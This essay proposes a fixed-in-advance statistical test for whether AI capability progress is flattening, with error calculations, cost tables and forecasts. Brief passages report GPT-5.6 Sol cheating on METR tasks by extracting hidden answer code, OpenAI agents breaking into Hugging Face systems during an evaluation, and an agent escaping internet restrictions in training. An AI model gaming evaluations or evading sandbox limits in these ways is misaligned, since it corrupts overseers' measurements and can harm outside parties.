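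Some sceptics have also shortened their forecasts. 80,000 Hours cites Helen Toner's observation that Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who once thought human-level AI was decades away, now put it at about ten years. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026 that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. None of these people has to raise money for Anthropic, as Amodei does, although people can also repeat a forecast of "ten years" out of habit.

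### What forecasts add to the data

Most of these forecasts add little evidence beyond the measurements they are based on. METR's report was the largest single reason for the AI Futures Project's November update, so counting both as evidence of acceleration counts much of the same evidence twice. The same problem applies to the later dates that forecasters gave in 2025, to the extent that they were based on the missing jump or on Ord's work on the cost of thinking.

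Forecasts are more informative when the forecaster has seen evidence that others haven't. METR's researchers read material that Anthropic later redacted, and Zvi notes that they had not expected substantial acceleration. Readers can therefore infer something about the redacted material from the researchers' change of mind. Outsiders who revised their forecasts afterwards were mostly trusting METR. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says the report changed the minds of experts who had thought self-improving AI was further off.

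Zvi thinks much of this update should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing rapid progress inside their companies. If he is right, part of the November shift corrected an earlier mistake, so its timing is weak evidence of when AI progress sped up.

Skilled forecasters may also interpret public facts better than most people. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which relatively bullish forecasters predicted 2025's benchmark scores correctly on average. They expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30 billion. A good record over one year is some reason to trust their short-term predictions, but nobody has a record of forecasting AGI's arrival. Greenblatt describes his own probabilities as "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning they change when he thinks about them again. Lifland's median for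 the Superhuman AI Researcher moved by about three years between August and November 2026, far more than AI itself can have changed in three months.

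## What evidence would show that the curve has turned

Forecasts of AGI shift too much to show when AI progress turned. It is better to decide what would count as a turn before the data arrive, because anyone who picks the measure, the starting date and the size of the slowdown afterwards can usually find one. New models broke the Wharton curve within a month, which shows the risk of calling a turn early.

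### A test fixed in advance

Such a test needs a measure with room at the top, a baseline rate, a minimum fall, a minimum duration and agreement between measures built in different ways. One version, starting on 1 January 2027, could look like this:

| Part of the test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Main measure | Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with old and new models scored in the same edition |
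| Baseline | 15 points a year, from 172 on the starting date |
| Minimum fall | To half the baseline rate |
| Minimum duration | 12 months |
| Agreement | The rate has also halved on a fixed set of real work tasks |

The starting level of 172 is GPT-6 Astra's September score of 167 plus four months of growth at the baseline rate. All models should be scored in the same edition because scores can differ between editions. For example, Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

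METR's time horizon would be a weaker second measure than performance on real work, because it overlaps with the ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. If both slowed together, the cause might affect only tasks with checkable answers.

A single index can also obscure a slowdown in one field. Lee's breakdown gives Astra a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. If mathematics kept rising while software engineering stalled, the overall score might fall too little to trigger the test. Epoch AI could publish both sub-scores alongside the test's result.

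Staff surveys should not be one of the measures. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered Anthropic's internal productivity polls very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

Epoch AI's April study of acceleration is a useful precedent because Epoch chose the main criterion in advance, then checked whether dropping any one observation would change the result. A finding that AI progress has begun to flatten should pass the same check.

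### How long a halved rate takes to show

If the best score normally rises by 15 points a year, halving that rate would leave it 3.75 points below the trend after six months and 7.5 points below after twelve. That gap is visible only if it is large compared with the usual spread of record scores around the trend. The four records from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra all lie within 2 points of a line with this slope, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Because four models are a small sample and the line's starting level is uncertain, 2 points is a safer estimate of the spread.

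The baseline rate has its own error. The 95% interval for the long-run rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extends about 20% either side of the estimate. For a rate of 15 points a year, that is 3 points, or a standard error of about 1.5. After T years, the total standard error of the gap is therefore

√(2² + (1.5 · T)²)

Suppose the test signals a bend only if the best score is more than two standard errors below the trend. If the trend has not changed, the chance of a false alarm is about 2%.

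| Time since the rate halved | Average shortfall | Shortfall needed for an alarm | Chance of detecting the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.75 points | 4.3 points | 40% |
| 9 months | 5.6 points | 4.6 points | 67% |
| 12 months | 7.5 points | 5.0 points | 84% |
| 18 months | 11.25 points | 6.0 points | 96% |

Six months is too short, because the test would miss a real halving of the rate more often than it would detect one. After a year, it would detect about five in six. For the test above, the trend reaches 187 in January 2028, and a best score below 182 would count as a bend. Smaller slowdowns are much harder to detect. If the rate fell by a quarter, the test would have a 31% chance of detecting it after a year and about a 50% chance after two.

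The best score rises in steps, so a record exactly on the trend falls 5 points behind it in four months if nobody releases a better model. The test should therefore end with the first new record set after twelve months. If none has appeared by fifteen months, the test should use the old record, since a long wait for a better model is also evidence of flattening.

The researchers who developed the method behind the ECI were more optimistic about how quickly it could detect a change. In their simulations, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. A halving would take about twice as long to detect at the same level of noise, because it removes only 7.5 points a year, whereas a doubling adds 15. The researchers also accepted many more false alarms. When nothing had changed, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending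 on the noise and the period observed.

With false alarms that common, a single alarm is weak evidence. If a method catches every real change but has a 38% false-alarm rate, an alarm should raise a reader's estimate that the pace has changed from 25% to only about 47%. An alarm from the stricter twelve-month test would raise it from 25% to about 92%. Both figures apply only if analysts check once, on the agreed date. Checking every month and stopping at the first alarm would bring back many of the false alarms.

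A fixed threshold can also narrowly miss a real change. When the researchers applied the method to actual data, they found that progress sped up 1.95-fold in April 2024, just short of their twofold threshold. Publishing the estimate and its interval along with the verdict would avoid most of this problem.

The time horizon estimate for a single model is even noisier. If the doubling time went from four months to eight, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year instead of eightfold, leaving it short by a factor of 2.8. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, is much wider than that, spanning a factor of 13.

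### Tests at their ceiling or floor

Scores on a saturated test level off even if models are still improving, as happened with MMLU. Evaluators can check for this by giving the same models a harder test and seeing whether their scores spread out again. When METR enlarged its test suite in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, so developers could help by keeping old models accessible to evaluators.

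METR's update of 20 November is the latest check of this kind. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February implies a doubling time of about four months. There was therefore no sign of a hidden plateau on harder tasks, though this comparison mixes two task suites and the figures are second-hand.

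Requiring a higher success rate also lets a test keep measuring progress for longer. Marcus pointed out in May that METR's old tasks still had plenty of headroom at a required success rate of 80% or 95%. But a stricter standard is more sensitive to flaws in the test and to stray failures on easy tasks.

Cheating by models can also distort the measured curve. METR (2026) began measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. If evaluators get better at catching cheating, measured progress can slow even when actual progress hasn't. To be convincing evidence, a bend should therefore appear whether evaluators count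 cheating attempts as failures or exclude them.

New tests leave models room to improve, but they may be too hard to show small gains. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of demanding professional work in eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law. The best model scored 12%. All the models scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), so that part of the test can't yet distinguish slow progress from none. Safety filters also lowered some scores. When cybersecurity, biology and alignment are left out, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first.

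The benchmark's makers plan to update it every three to six months. A baseline will require at least a year of results, so the benchmark will be more useful for a test in 2028 than in 2027.

METR's new judgement tasks have the same limitation. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America. This shows a large gap between models and people but not how fast the gap is closing.

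### Unreleased models and rising spending

Public scores can flatten because companies wait longer to release their best models. Suppose the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grows from two months to five over a year. Public scores would then show only nine months of progress for that year, so a steady gain of 15 points a year would look like 11.25. The delay would have to grow by six months in one year to make the rate appear to halve.

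Researchers can check whether progress has flattened by plotting models according to when their training finished. Developers could publish that date at release, or an evaluator with inside access could score models before release, as METR did at Anthropic for three models. METR's public tracker adds another delay because it may measure models late or skip them.

Rising spending has the opposite effect, because it can keep records on trend while returns fall. Analysts can check for this by following the best score at a fixed budget, or the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks. Dividing GDPx's average cost per task by the success rate gives an estimate of the second:

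| Model | Score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51.41 | $428 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 | $149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 | $562 |

Opus 5.5 ranks first by score, but Gemini 4 Carbon completes tasks for about a third of the cost. If the best score reached 20% next year while the cost per completed task tripled, much of the gain would have come from higher spending.

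The latest releases don't fit that pattern. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra improved on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's cost. The figure is OpenAI's own and comes from one benchmark.

OpenAI's use of agents is harder to interpret. At list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September. Usage at the 90th percentile was $23,000 a day, up 105%. The increase could mean that each success costs more, or that researchers find agents worth using for more of their work. To settle this, OpenAI would have to publish the cost per successful task.

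The same check applies to training. If compute grows fivefold a year and the ECI rises by 15 points, each tenfold increase in compute comes with a gain of about 21 points, including the effect of better algorithms. If compute growth sped up to tenfold a year and the index still rose by 15 points, the gain per tenfold increase would fall to 15, but the capability trend alone would look the same.

### Pauses in training

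Companies can also slow down on purpose, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did so to some extent in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

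Anthropic suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would not resume until it was confident in additional safeguards, and it gave no date.

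It is unclear whether that pause has ended. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, but it may have done most of the training before the pause. The rise in agent use in October shows that there was no company-wide stop to tool use, though researchers may have used models that the pause did not cover. Anthropic finished training another unreleased model in September or October, so its partial suspension did not stop development for long.

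Short pauses barely affect the ECI. A two-week pause would leave it 0.6 points below the baseline trend. A three-month pause would leave it 3.75 points below, the same shortfall as six months of progress at half speed, so a long pause could easily be mistaken for a technical limit.

One way to tell a pause from a technical limit is to measure the rate of progress without counting the weeks in which the leading developers were paused. Another is to watch what happens when they resume. After a pause, progress should return to at least its old rate, and perhaps exceed it for a while as researchers try ideas they have saved up. If developers had reached a technical limit, they would keep training and spending but gain less from it. Their rivals would probably run into the same problem, whereas a pause at one company leaves the others free to set the next record.

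Companies' own explanations for a delay aren't enough, because a developer with a weak new model could claim it was being cautious. Outsiders can tell little from a cancelled release, as the shelved models of 2026 show. An outside evaluator could check whether training runs had stopped and whether the last results before the pause fit the earlier trend.

Cuts in spending are harder to classify. A cut is evidence for the bear case if a company buys fewer chips because investors won't pay for more, but not if it does so because it judges faster progress unsafe. A company might well have both reasons at once.

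### What each view expects in 2027

The table shows which results would favour each view, assuming no long pause. The forecasts for real work extend OpenAI's results from March to October on a log-odds scale, so they level off near 100%.

| Observation in 2027 | Progress is already flattening | No bend yet | Bend in about 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the best ECI score | 7.5 points or less | 15 points or more | Near 15 at first, then half that rate |
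| 80% horizon on METR's new tasks | Grows less than threefold | Grows eightfold or more | Grows quickly at first, then doubles every 7 months or so |
| OpenAI's success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, 46% in October 2026 | 68% or less by October | About 84% or more by October | Between the two |
| Cost per completed task, for fixed tasks | Stops falling or rises | Keeps falling | Starts to rise as gains depend on longer thinking |
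| Growth in training compute | Slows, or continues with smaller gains | About fivefold, with similar gains | Continues, but reasoning training no longer grows faster than the total |

People who expect a bend in about 2030 predict much the same for 2027 as people who expect none. The two left-hand columns differ most on the ECI and on real work, so these measures best distinguish between them. Compute is the least useful measure, because its growth could slow a year or more before progress in capability does.

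OpenAI's figure needs a fixed mix of tasks, since researchers may change what they delegate. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) suggests a cleaner design. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard it expects of an employee. Giving new models the same tasks, with graders who don't know which model did the work, would show how quickly the gap closes.

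### Forecasts already on record

Some published forecasts already serve as tests. In the table, METR's reported work week counts as 40 hours.

| Forecast | What it implied | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025: the time horizon doubles every 170 days | About 17 hours by September 2026 | About 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra |
| Return to seven-month doubling, if it had begun in February 2026 | About 24 hours by September 2026 | About 40 hours |
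| AI Futures Project's fastest model, August 2026 | Under a 4% chance that AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November | Its members inferred about that speed-up from METR's report on Anthropic |

Zvi adds that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's range for Anthropic's overall acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, starts at the top of that forecast, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, similarly judged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress.

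All these forecasts underestimated progress, whereas a recent bend in the curve would have led them to overestimate it. But the first two results depend on METR's second-hand figure and the third on one company's internal data. None of them measures real work across the industry.

A forecast can also be too vague to test whether the curve has turned. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extrapolated to a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, but did not say how many hours it counted as a week. To reach 17 weeks from GPT-6 Astra's level, the horizon would have to double about every six months if a week is 40 hours, which would be a clear slowdown, but every four months if a week is 168 hours, which would be no slowdown.

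The AI Futures Project's expectation of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is also a poor test of whether progress has flattened. If none has appeared by 2028, the case for rapid acceleration will be weaker, but AI could still have improved at its old rate throughout 2027.

### Data that companies could publish

The most useful missing data would come from real work. Naam calls for a "race to the top" in transparency among AI companies. OpenAI could improve its figures by using a fixed sample of tasks, removing the impossible ones, and reporting the cost of each success. OpenAI says laboratories should have to track and report signs that AI is accelerating its own development, and these figures would fit well in such reports.

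Developers could also disclose how much compute each major training run used, when it finished and how long any pause lasted. If they think exact figures would help competitors, they could give them to an evaluator who publishes only growth rates and ranges. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed that giving an evaluator access is not enough. Before the work starts, the developer and evaluator would also have to agree on which summary figures the evaluator may publish, whatever they turn out to be.
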